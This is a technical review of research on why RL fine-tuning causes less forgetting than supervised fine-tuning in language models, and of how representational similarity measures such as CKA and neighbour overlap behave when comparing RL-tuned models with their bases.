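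They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They tested the language models' old abilities on six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL-tuned models' scores on old tasks stayed almost constant, while the SFT models' scores fell.

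To find out which feature of RL was responsible, they compared four training objectives on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from wrong answers too | Learns from right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Answers collected beforehand | SimPO | SFT |

Models trained with the two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, reached the same accuracy as models trained with the other methods, but had a smaller KL divergence from the base model and forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. These results are fairly direct evidence that on-policy training keeps drift small, although they come from one task and one small model.

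Most of the comparison of drift measures used the digit-parity task, where training takes little enough compute to run about 500 times per method. A small network first learned to label both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Forgetting was measured as how much worse the network became at labeling clothing. A quadratic curve was then fitted for each drift measure, with R² giving the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

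| Change from the base, digit task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation of outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

Update sparsity was not a useful predictor because it vanished in float32. The fit with forward KL was weaker for the language models, at 0.71, which the paper attributes to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. The table covers only the digit task, so it does not show that KL beats weight or activation measures by a similar margin in language models.

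An intervention in the digit task supports the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which always-correct label distribution was closest to the base model's, then used SFT to train a network on labels from it. This network forgot even less than the RL-tuned one. SFT on labels from an RL-tuned network matched that network's results. In this task, then, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the algorithm used to train it.

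### Later tests of the forgetting law

The finding that RL forgets less than SFT has held up well in comparable experiments. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested it on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, SFT raised the model's score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. They traced the advantage to on-policy data, because removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and SFT also forgot little when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. *GFT* likewise found that SFT moved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model furthest from its base in KL, while GRPO kept it close.

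Forgetting under SFT also depends on the source of the training examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a Qwen model to train another Qwen model and a Gemma model, and the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. The trained Qwen model also beat the RL-tuned models on one difficult science test. Comparisons of SFT with RL therefore partly reflect how much the teacher's typical outputs differ from the student's.

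The claim that KL on the new task predicts forgetting has weaker support. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 (an R² of 0.27 for a straight line), and forgetting did not always increase with KL. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), which trained models on new documents without RL, found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. It had only six data points per setting, so neither result is firm. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as models moved further from their bases in KL, but larger models lost less, and KL alone could not predict how much a model would forget. Some theoretical work, such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), assumes this relationship and so doesn't test it.

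Luo and colleagues offer a plausible reason why KL on the new task tracks forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others. They used RL to train models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and found that the models forgot substantially. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn. The penalty covers only prompts from the current task, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier tasks. They argue that KL on the new task is a good substitute for measuring change on the old ones only when the new and old prompts are similar.

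### The nearest correct policy

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges on the always-correct policy nearest its starting policy, for a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses and a reward of 1 or 0. "Nearest" means the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π is the final policy and π₀ the starting one. The proof models RL as two repeated steps. First, sampling from the current policy and keeping only correct responses produces the always-correct distribution nearest to that policy. Then a policy-gradient update moves the model towards this distribution.

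The proof requires the model's possible policies to form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that neural networks do not generally belong to. The family must also contain an always-correct policy, and each update must reach its target exactly or with errors that have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not meet the first condition. They also assume that every policy in the family gives every response some probability. If any response is wrong, no such policy can always be correct, so the theorem can at best describe a limit that training approaches.

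The theorem minimizes reverse KL, while the forgetting law uses forward KL, which is infinite at that limit. For any fixed accuracy below 100%, though, the same policy is nearest in both directions. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why by splitting either direction of KL into three parts, which measure changes in how often the model is right, which right answers it gives, and which wrong answers it gives. The last two parts are zero when the model keeps its original proportions among right answers and among wrong ones. In the example, the nearest policy to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) at the new accuracy is (0.72, 0.18, 0.10).

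It is doubtful that RL keeps these proportions. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that the reward does not distinguish between correct answers, so the training process determines their relative probabilities. Under GRPO, the model samples its likelier correct answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. They prove that, in a simplified model, the ratio of a likelier correct answer's probability to a less likely one's tends to grow at every step. Once an answer is too rare to appear in the samples, training cannot bring it back. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that training is most likely to reinforce the correct answers the base model already favours.

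The effect occurs even without sampling noise. Suppose the example model has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient in very small steps. When it reaches 90% accuracy, its probabilities are about (0.816, 0.084, 0.100) instead of (0.72, 0.18, 0.10), and with endless training it would answer only A. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such small steps fall short of their targets by amounts whose sum grows without limit. But in practice, people train networks with small steps.

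A KL penalty should counteract this. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that with a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, but it also cites several studies in which RLVR reduced diversity anyway. The restriction to two reward levels also matters. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case with a best answer and a slightly worse one that the base model prefers. In this case, even with exact gradients, training has to pass through policies with exponentially worse coverage of good answers before it can settle near the best one.

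### Two lineages that each make the smallest move

The earlier example of a picture of a 4 showed that two lineages can move apart or closer together when RL takes each to its nearest always-correct policy. Two similar examples, also with invented numbers, show how the drifts compare. In the first, B1 is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and B2 is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), so they prefer different correct answers. RL takes them to R1 = (0.8, 0.2, 0) and R2 = (0.2, 0.8, 0), which doubles the total variation distance between them from 0.3 to 0.6.

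In the second pair, the base models differ only in which wrong answer they give, and D is added as a second wrong answer. B1 is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0) and B2 is (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.5). Both become (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) after training, so the distance between them falls from 0.5 to zero. The reverse KL drift is 0.69 for every model in both pairs.

A general formula covers both cases. Let z be the accuracy that the two bases share and α the accuracy that both reach by the smallest move. Let c be the total variation between their answers when both are right, and w the total variation when both are wrong. The distance is zc + (1 − z)w before RL and αc + (1 − α)w after it, so the excess divergence is

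E = (α − z)(c − w)

In the first pair, c is 0.6 and w is 0. In the second, c is 0 and w is 1. If RL raises accuracy only from 50% to 55%, each model's reverse KL drift is just 0.005. The distance between the models still grows from 0.30 to 0.33 in the first pair and shrinks from 0.50 to 0.45 in the second. So even a small KL drift doesn't determine whether two models move apart or closer together.

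The tendency to favour likelier answers can enlarge the change considerably. If the first pair follows the exact gradient to 90% accuracy, the distance between the models is 0.73, compared with 0.54 for the smallest moves. But each model's reverse KL drift is only slightly larger, 0.41 instead of 0.37, a difference that could easily be mistaken for estimation error.

The same tendency can also bring models together. Suppose the bases are (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), so that A is the most likely correct answer for both. The smallest changes that achieve perfect accuracy would increase the distance from 0.1 to 0.2, but training each model to give only its most likely correct answer would reduce it to zero. Whether sharpening separates lineages therefore depends on whether their most likely correct answers differ. It also depends on the training objective. Lochab and colleagues add a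 penalty that favours equal use of all correct answers, and the best policy under it is the same for every base, so models that reached it would have the same output distribution.

Chance can produce similar differences between models of the same lineage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple model, exact gradients preserve an initial symmetry between correct answers and finite samples disturb it. When Lochab and colleagues started a small simulated policy with equal probabilities for its correct answers, GRPO made an arbitrary one dominant. Two runs from the same base could therefore give different answers from each other almost every time. On such a prompt, the noise floor would be close to the largest possible distance, and a large gap between two lineages would be no evidence that pretraining caused it.

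## Measures of representational similarity and what each ignores

Activations can be compared even between models with different architectures or tokenizers, but it is hard to decide what should count as a difference. A measure that ignores too little will treat two models as different when they compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, while one that ignores too much will miss real changes.

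### One matrix per model

The researcher first chooses comparison inputs, the texts that both models will read. Running one model on them and recording one layer's activations gives a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Doing the same with the other model gives a matrix Y, where each row comes from the same text as the corresponding row of X. X and Y may have different numbers of columns. The researcher usually subtracts each column's average, so that adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't affect the comparison.

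A row can stand for a whole text or a single token. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one row per token and sort measures by which changes to the representations leave their scores the same. They use most of the formulas below to compare RL-tuned models with their bases.

### From strict measures to lenient ones

Dimension-wise correlation pairs each neuron with the neuron in the same position in the other model:

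ρⱼ = (Xⱼ · Yⱼ) / (‖Xⱼ‖ ‖Yⱼ‖)

Xⱼ is column j of X, and the score is the average of ρⱼ over all neurons. The score is meaningful only within a lineage, where both models have the same neuron order.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A second model has the same four points rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron's values change from 1, 0, −1, 0 to 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71. The correlation between these lists is 0.71, as it is for the second neuron, yet every distance and angle between the points is unchanged. If the second model instead had the original points with its two neurons swapped, each neuron's correlation would be 0.

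A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a label, such as the topic of a text, from a weighted sum of activations. To test transfer, the researcher fits the probe on X, freezes its weights and applies it to Y:

prediction = Yw + b, with w and b fitted on X

If the frozen probe works nearly as well on Y, the label can be read from the same direction in both models. Chan and colleagues class this as a comparison of function, their most abstract level, but its result depends on the coordinates. In the example, a probe that reads off the first neuron should give 0 for the point (0, 1), but after the rotation it gives −0.71. A new probe fitted on Y would make no error. A frozen probe does ignore changes in directions that it does not use.

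Transferring a probe between models from different lineages requires fitting a map between their activations, and the map may account for part of any success. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* studies stitching, in which a trained layer connects the first part of one network to the last part of another. It reports that networks trained for entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, could be stitched successfully into image classifiers.

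Orthogonal Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one set of points closest to the other:

distance = min ‖XO − Y‖, over all orthogonal matrices O

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the points without stretching them, and swapping neurons is a special case. The distance is therefore zero for both the rotated points and the swapped neurons. Doubling all of Y's activations would increase the distance, so researchers often scale both matrices to the same norm first.

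Chan and colleagues calculate how evenly each row of the best O spreads over the columns, and turn this into a score that is 1 when every neuron maps to a single neuron and 0 when every neuron maps equally to all of them. The swap scores 1 and the 45-degree rotation scores 0, whereas dimension-wise correlation scores the rotation higher than the swap.

Linear CKA does not need to find a rotation. It starts from a table for each model, K = XXᵀ or L = YYᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is large when inputs i and j have large activations that point the same way. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. With centred columns, this equals

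CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Rotation leaves each table unchanged and doubling all activations multiplies it by four, so neither affects the cosine. The rotated points therefore have a CKA of 1 with the originals. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks. It became popular partly because it matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which several older measures failed to do.

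Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only which inputs are close together. For each input, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that appears in both lists:

overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Neighbour overlap also ignores rotation, uniform scaling and any distortion that keeps distances in the same order, such as taking the square root of each distance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that such a distortion alone can make two models pass a test based on neighbour overlap and fail one based on CKA.

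Published overlap figures are not always comparable. Chan and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two lists combined. With k = 10 and five shared neighbours, that gives 5/15, or 0.33, whereas the formula above gives 0.5.

CKNNA, a local variant of CKA, comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the paper by Huh and colleagues that gave the hypothesis its name. It keeps CKA's tables but counts only pairs of neighbours:

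CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) A(L, L))

A(K, L) is the sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ, after centring, over pairs of different inputs i and j where j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models. The score behaves much like neighbour overlap when k is small and is essentially CKA when k covers all inputs.

The table shows whether each score stays the same when a researcher alters one of the two models in a particular way.

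| Measure | Swap two neurons | Rotate all activations | Double all activations | Double one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension-wise correlation | changes | changes | same | same |
| Transferred linear probe | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Procrustes distance | same | same | changes, unless normalized | changes |
| Linear CKA and CKNNA | same | same | same | changes |
| Neighbour overlap | same | same | same | can change |

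The order is only approximate, since dimension-wise correlation is unaffected by doubling one neuron and CKA is not. (A probe that gives the altered neurons no weight would also be unaffected.)

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of measures, ignores all four changes and every other invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure with this property can be meaningful when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, because some linear map will then usually turn any set of activations exactly into any other, making all models look the same.

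### How CKA can be too high or too low

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features. One tracks the length of the text and has a variance of 100, and the other tracks whether the reasoning contains a mistake and has a variance of 1. A second model has the same length feature, but in place of the mistake feature it has an unrelated one, also with a variance of 1. Only the length feature contributes to the numerator of CKA:

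CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999

The second model has lost all its information about mistakes, so a probe for them would fail. Dimension-wise correlation would drop to 0.5. With enough inputs, neighbour overlap would probably drop too, because many texts would have almost the same length and the smaller feature would determine which were closest.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment with a similar result in real networks, where removing low-variance components made a probe much less accurate but barely affected CKA.

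Their own theorem concerns the opposite error. They take two identical sets of activations and shift some of the points in one set by the same amount in the same direction. As the shift grows, CKA falls towards a limit that is often close to zero. When a single point moves, the limit is

1/(n − 1) × (squared length of that point / average squared length) × √(effective dimension)

where n is the number of inputs and the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. With 10,000 inputs, a point of typical length and an effective dimension of 100, it is about 0.001.

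In an experiment on an image classifier, shifting the representations of a whole class of images lowered CKA to nearly zero, even though the shift did not cross the boundaries between classes. One linear classifier could still sort both the original and shifted representations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the representation of one image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, but only when the shift was very large.

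They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while preserving its outputs. One target was a grid of scores that formed a Christmas tree. The retrained network came close to matching this grid, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5%.

RL does not train a model to change its CKA, so the Christmas tree example is weak evidence about RL. A shift in the representations of one group of inputs is more likely in practice. For example, training could move the representations of all refused prompts in the same direction. This would matter only if later layers used that direction, but CKA would be equally low either way. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that these problems may never arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures together, with Procrustes as one candidate.

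Repeating features can also lower CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose two models both have features u and v with equal variance, but one has 100 copies of u and the other has 100 copies of v. Their CKA is 0.02, even though a linear readout can extract the same information from either model. Noise can lower CKA too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of two identical sets of activations and derives a ceiling on CKA of roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the signal and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the ceiling is about 0.1.

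One minus CKA also violates the triangle inequality, so the bound on excess divergence, |E| ≤ δ1 + δ2, fails for it. Suppose one model has only feature u, another has only an unrelated feature v, and a third has both with equal variance. By this measure, the third model is 0.29 from each of the others, but they are 1 from each other. The bound does hold for the angle whose cosine is CKA (45, 45 and 90 degrees in this example) and for Procrustes distance.

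### CKA as average agreement between readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) partly defend CKA by showing that it is related to what a network's later layers could extract. They assign an arbitrary target number to each input and find the best linear readout of those targets from each model, with a penalty on large readout weights. They then multiply the two models' predictions for each input and add up the products. When this sum is averaged over random targets that are uncorrelated between inputs, and normalized so that identical models score 1, it equals linear CKA.

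The score is 0.9999 because of the penalty on large weights. A feature with a hundredth of the variance needs weights ten times as large to produce a signal of the same size, so the penalty nearly removes its contribution. If the penalty instead applies to the size of the readout's output, the same procedure gives a CCA score, which is 0.5 in that example.

CKA can fall sharply while one classifier keeps working, because CKA averages over many targets and the class labels are only one of them. The shift leaves the labels readable but adds a very strong direction to one model's representations, and that direction dominates the average over the other targets.

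Harvey and colleagues' result gives CKA a clear meaning but does not show that it tracks behaviour. Most random targets are irrelevant to a network's task, while later layers may depend on a few particular features. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, disabled groups of neurons and checked whether similarity scores tracked the effects. Every measure they tried tracked the loss of decodable information more closely than the loss of performance. Procrustes and CKA did better than CCA methods on average, but their advantage was smaller for performance. Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, built pairs of networks with very high CKA and entirely different outputs.

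Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance, suitably normalized, guarantees a small average difference between the models' readouts. But the average difference can be small even when the Procrustes distance is not, if the models differ slightly in many directions at once. In the length-and-mistake example, the normalized Procrustes distance is about 10% of its maximum, while the CKA angle is about 1% of its maximum.

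### Too few inputs and too many layers

Ordinary CKA is biased upwards when a layer has many neurons and the researcher uses few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for matrices of random numbers. When both have D columns and n rows, it reduces to

CKA ≈ D / (D + n + 1)

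Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would have an ordinary CKA score of about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. This bias comes largely from the diagonals of the two tables of similarities between inputs, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA corrects for it and gives random matrices a score near zero. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA fell to zero.

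Computing CKA directly requires keeping the activations for every input in memory, which is impractical for large sets of inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) instead estimates CKA from small batches, setting the diagonals of the similarity matrices to zero.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives as k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The overlap still depends on k and n. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out, it rises trivially to 1 as k approaches n. Adding inputs with k fixed makes the test harder, because the 10 nearest neighbours among a million texts are far more alike than the 10 nearest among a thousand.

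Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. For two 32-layer models, this is the highest of 1,024 scores, so it will be higher than a typical score even if the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for this by shuffling the inputs of one model many times and repeating the whole search each time. If τ is a threshold that the highest score from shuffled data rarely exceeds, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when the highest observed score s is above τ, and zero otherwise.

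After this correction, global measures such as CKA largely stopped showing greater similarity in larger models, while neighbour overlap stayed well above chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* cautions that this contrast may depend partly on calibrating the best match over layers. Either way, a rise in one score does not imply that every aspect of the geometry is converging, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes.

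### Tokens or whole texts

Using one row per token instead of one per text gives far more rows, but they are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so 100,000 tokens from 30 texts contain much less information than 100,000 separate texts. Shuffling individual tokens to estimate the chance level also breaks up runs of similar activations, which can make the estimate too low. A token's nearest neighbours in activation space may also be the tokens beside it in the text, in which case a high overlap shows little more than that both models were given the same passage.

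The alternative, pooling, reduces each text to one row, usually the average of the activations over all its tokens or the activations at the last token. Averaging dilutes changes that affect only a few tokens. If training shifts the activations by one unit at 20 of 1,000 positions, the average moves by 0.02. This matters for RL because the Qwen Pilot Team found that RL had changed the output distribution at only a small share of positions. Using the last token avoids this dilution but misses earlier changes that don't persist to the end of the text.

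Models from lineages with different tokenizers split text differently, so their tokens cannot be paired one to one. A researcher can instead pool activations over each whole text or take them at the end of each word, where both models have read the same characters.

### The choice of comparison inputs

Two models can be similar on one set of inputs and much less similar on another. Yellapragada trained two image networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The CKA between them was 0.77 on new images of the kind they had trained on and 0.50 on images from a different collection.

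In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) used 64 vision models and 23 sets of images to test how well the similarities between models on one set predicted those on another. The correlation averaged 0.756 across pairs of image sets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The ranking of model pairs was therefore fairly consistent across sets, but the similarity scores themselves often were not. On some sets, models with similar activations also had similar accuracy, but on ImageNet, a large and varied collection, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar activations. They also found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA for a collection of ImageNet's size, though this may not hold for tokens from a few long texts.

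These are vision models, but the measured similarity of language models probably also depends on the inputs, just as the KL divergence between two models depends on the prompts.

### Why fixed text can miss what RL changed

Except for the transferred probe, every measure described here pairs each row of X with the same row of Y, so both models must read the same text, although in ordinary use each would write its own. Chan and colleagues had a third model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only the solutions that another model judged correct, which left 32 of 57 for the hardest problems. They also used a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

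This setup measures how similarly the two models process the same reasoning, but not how often either would produce it. In the earlier example of a model that RL has taught to check its work, the base model may process a check much as the RL model does once the check has begun. CKA over thousands of tokens of fixed text would then be close to 1, even if RL had raised the share of responses that include a check from 1% to 30%.

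Fixed text can also leave out the situations where the models differ. If RL has taught a model to recover from a certain kind of error, correct solutions by a stronger model may never contain that error.

Using responses from both models, as with output distributions, would cover more of these situations, but it would still compare the models only on words already chosen. If each model read only its own responses, row 7 of X and row 7 of Y would come from different texts, so only the transferred probe would still work, and it would need labels for both sets of responses. That probe tests whether a label can be read from the same direction in both models. To detect a change in how often a model does something, a researcher also has to count how often it happens.

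## What representational similarity shows after RL

An RL-tuned language model and its base usually have almost the same overall arrangement of activations when run on the same text, though the nearest neighbours of individual inputs can still change a good deal. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures this overall similarity. If CKA stays close to 1 between each of two base models and its RL-tuned version, RL can have moved the two models only a limited distance apart on that measure. Their behaviour can still change substantially when CKA hardly changes.

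### Three comparisons with the base

Runwal and colleagues compared midtrained checkpoints with their RL-tuned descendants for three 8-billion-parameter models: Granite-3.3, Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-H. They used 200 texts each from Wikipedia, C4 (a collection of web pages) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each text, then calculated linear CKA between the two checkpoints. Every layer of every model scored above 0.998 on all three kinds of text. The lowest score in their table is 0.9993, for Nemotron-H on the mathematics problems.

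Midtraining changed the same models far more. CKA between the pretrained and midtrained checkpoints fell to about 0.63 in Granite-3.3's last layer on mathematics, 0.71 in one layer of Llama 3.1 on web text, and 0.41 in one layer of Nemotron-H on mathematics.

Low scores such as 0.41 matter because they show that CKA could have picked up a large change, even though the study's method biases it upwards. The study applied the ordinary formula to repeated samples of only 100 texts. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two unrelated layers of 4,096 random neurons would score 0.98 on a sample that small. The bias should be smaller for real activations, because they vary in far fewer directions than random numbers do. CKA could still have missed a change at a few tokens, because averaging over a text dilutes it. The mathematics texts also contained only problems, not the long solutions that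 RL trains a model to write.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared representations because a lower benchmark score may only mean that a model has changed how it formats its answers. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a neighbour-based variant of CKA, on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. Similarity to the base model, the already fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, was 0.94 for an RL-tuned model and 0.56 for an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task.

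Matching the models on accuracy rules out the explanation that the SFT model had just learned more. The difference may still come from the training text rather than the reward, since other models wrote many of the SFT answers (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry).

The longest RL training was in the main comparison by Chan and colleagues. Their base was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to reason by SFT on another model's solutions. Its descendant, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, had gone through prolonged RLVR. On tokens from Qwen3-32B's solutions to hard mathematics problems, CKA between the two stayed high. A linear probe for the topic of news articles, fitted on the base, also transferred well to the descendant. Neighbour overlap was much lower:

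| Neighbours per token (k) | Prolonged RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.132 |

Chan and colleagues define overlap in a way that makes these scores lower than the share of neighbours that each model kept. If every token had the average score, the RL-tuned model would have kept 63%, 65% and 73% of each token's neighbours. These figures are upper limits, and the true shares are lower if the scores vary between tokens.

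The two columns start from different models. The SFT column compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that RL then started from. SFT had to teach a mathematics model to write long chains of reasoning, which it could already do when RL began. The table therefore can't show that RL disturbs neighbourhoods less than SFT does from the same starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for that, because both of their models had the same base.

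Chan and colleagues score the best rotation between two models, giving it a 1 when every neuron maps to a single neuron. On the mathematics solutions, the prolonged-RL pair scored 0.16, close to the SFT pair's 0.11, while six other RLVR pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.99. The paper nevertheless describes the prolonged-RL pair's map as nearly one-to-one. On MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, the prolonged-RL pair scored 0.83 and the other six RLVR pairs scored above 0.96.

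RL seems to mix neurons more on text that resembles its training problems and when it runs for longer. CKA ignores rotation, so it can stay high however much the neurons mix. The mixing score should be read with some caution because the best rotation is poorly determined in directions where activations hardly vary. Small changes in those directions could therefore lower the score a lot.

### How neighbours can change when CKA does not

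CKA depends mostly on the largest differences between inputs, while a list of nearest neighbours depends on the smallest. Suppose a layer has one neuron and six texts, three about cooking and three about law. RL swaps two texts within each topic:

| | Cooking A | Cooking B | Cooking C | Law A | Law B | Law C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| After RL | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

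Before RL, the nearest neighbours of cooking texts A, B and C are B, A and B, respectively. After RL, they are C, C and A. The law texts' nearest neighbours change in the same way, so the neighbour overlap at k = 1 is zero. CKA is still 0.999 because the gap between the cooking and law texts accounts for nearly all the variance.

Chan and colleagues' probe classified news articles by topic, a broad distinction that RL on mathematics is unlikely to disturb. A probe that separates cooking from law would keep working for the same reason. A probe for whether a reasoning step is correct would be a harder test.

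In real models, the change in neighbours could be important or trivial. The new neighbours might group reasoning steps by purpose, roughly as Chan and colleagues suggest. But among many thousands of tokens, one token may have dozens of neighbours at almost the same distance, and any small change to the weights will reorder them. The rise in overlap with k fits this second explanation, because a neighbour that moves from fifth place to eighth counts as lost when k is 5 but not when k is 10.

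### The noise floor that overlap needs

A second RL run that differed only in random seed would help separate the two explanations. Suppose each run has an overlap of 0.48 with the base at k = 10. If the two runs also have an overlap of about 0.48 with each other, much of the rearrangement is specific to each run. If their overlap is 0.9, RL rearranged the neighbours in much the same way both times, and it would make sense to look for what the new neighbours have in common.

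Chan and colleagues had two RL-tuned descendants of Qwen3-4B, trained with different algorithms, but reported comparing each only with the base, not with the other. A control that needs less compute would be to add random noise the same size as the RL update to the base's weights and measure how much the overlap falls.

Their claim that the rearrangement is irreversible also needs a noise floor. They trained both the base and the RL-tuned model further to produce embeddings, lists of numbers used to search for texts by meaning. The two models' neurons became much better aligned, but the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.484 to 0.474. As a noise floor, two embedding models trained from the same base with different seeds might not overlap much more than that. The embedding training also didn't reward the models for restoring their old neighbours.

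### What a small drift in CKA allows between lineages

None of these studies measures whether RL moved separate lineages apart. For CKA, though, the drift within each lineage limits how much the similarity between two lineages could have changed. If we measure distance as the angle whose cosine is CKA, then |E| ≤ δ1 + δ2, where E is the change in the angle between the two lineages, and δ1 and δ2 are the angles between each base model and its RL-trained version.

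A CKA of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees. Suppose that two lineages have a CKA of 0.80 with each other before RL, which is an angle of 36.9 degrees, and that each drifts by 3.6 degrees. Afterwards the angle between them is at most 44.1 degrees and at least 29.6 degrees:

cos 44.1° ≈ 0.72 and cos 29.6° ≈ 0.87

RL could therefore move their CKA to anywhere between about 0.72 and 0.87. This range is calculated from an invented starting value of 0.80, and it assumes that both lineages drift as little as the models in *PRISM*. It also assumes that all four models read the same texts and that the researcher uses the same layers and the same way of averaging over tokens throughout.

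The limit loosens quickly as drift grows:

| CKA between each model and its base | Drift | Possible CKA between lineages after RL, if 0.80 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9993 | 2.1° | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 0.998 | 3.6° | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.29 to 1.00 |

If RL lowers each model's CKA with its base from 1 to 0.998, CKA between the two lineages can fall by as much as 0.08, from 0.80 to 0.72. Near 1, CKA falls with the square of the angle, so it understates small drifts. The CKA between lineages would fall to 0.72 only if the two models moved directly away from each other. If they moved in unrelated directions, it would fall only to about 0.80 × 0.998 × 0.998, or 0.797.

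The calculation doesn't work for CKNNA, because CKNNA is not the cosine of an angle in one fixed space. The pairs of inputs it counts depend on which two models are being compared.

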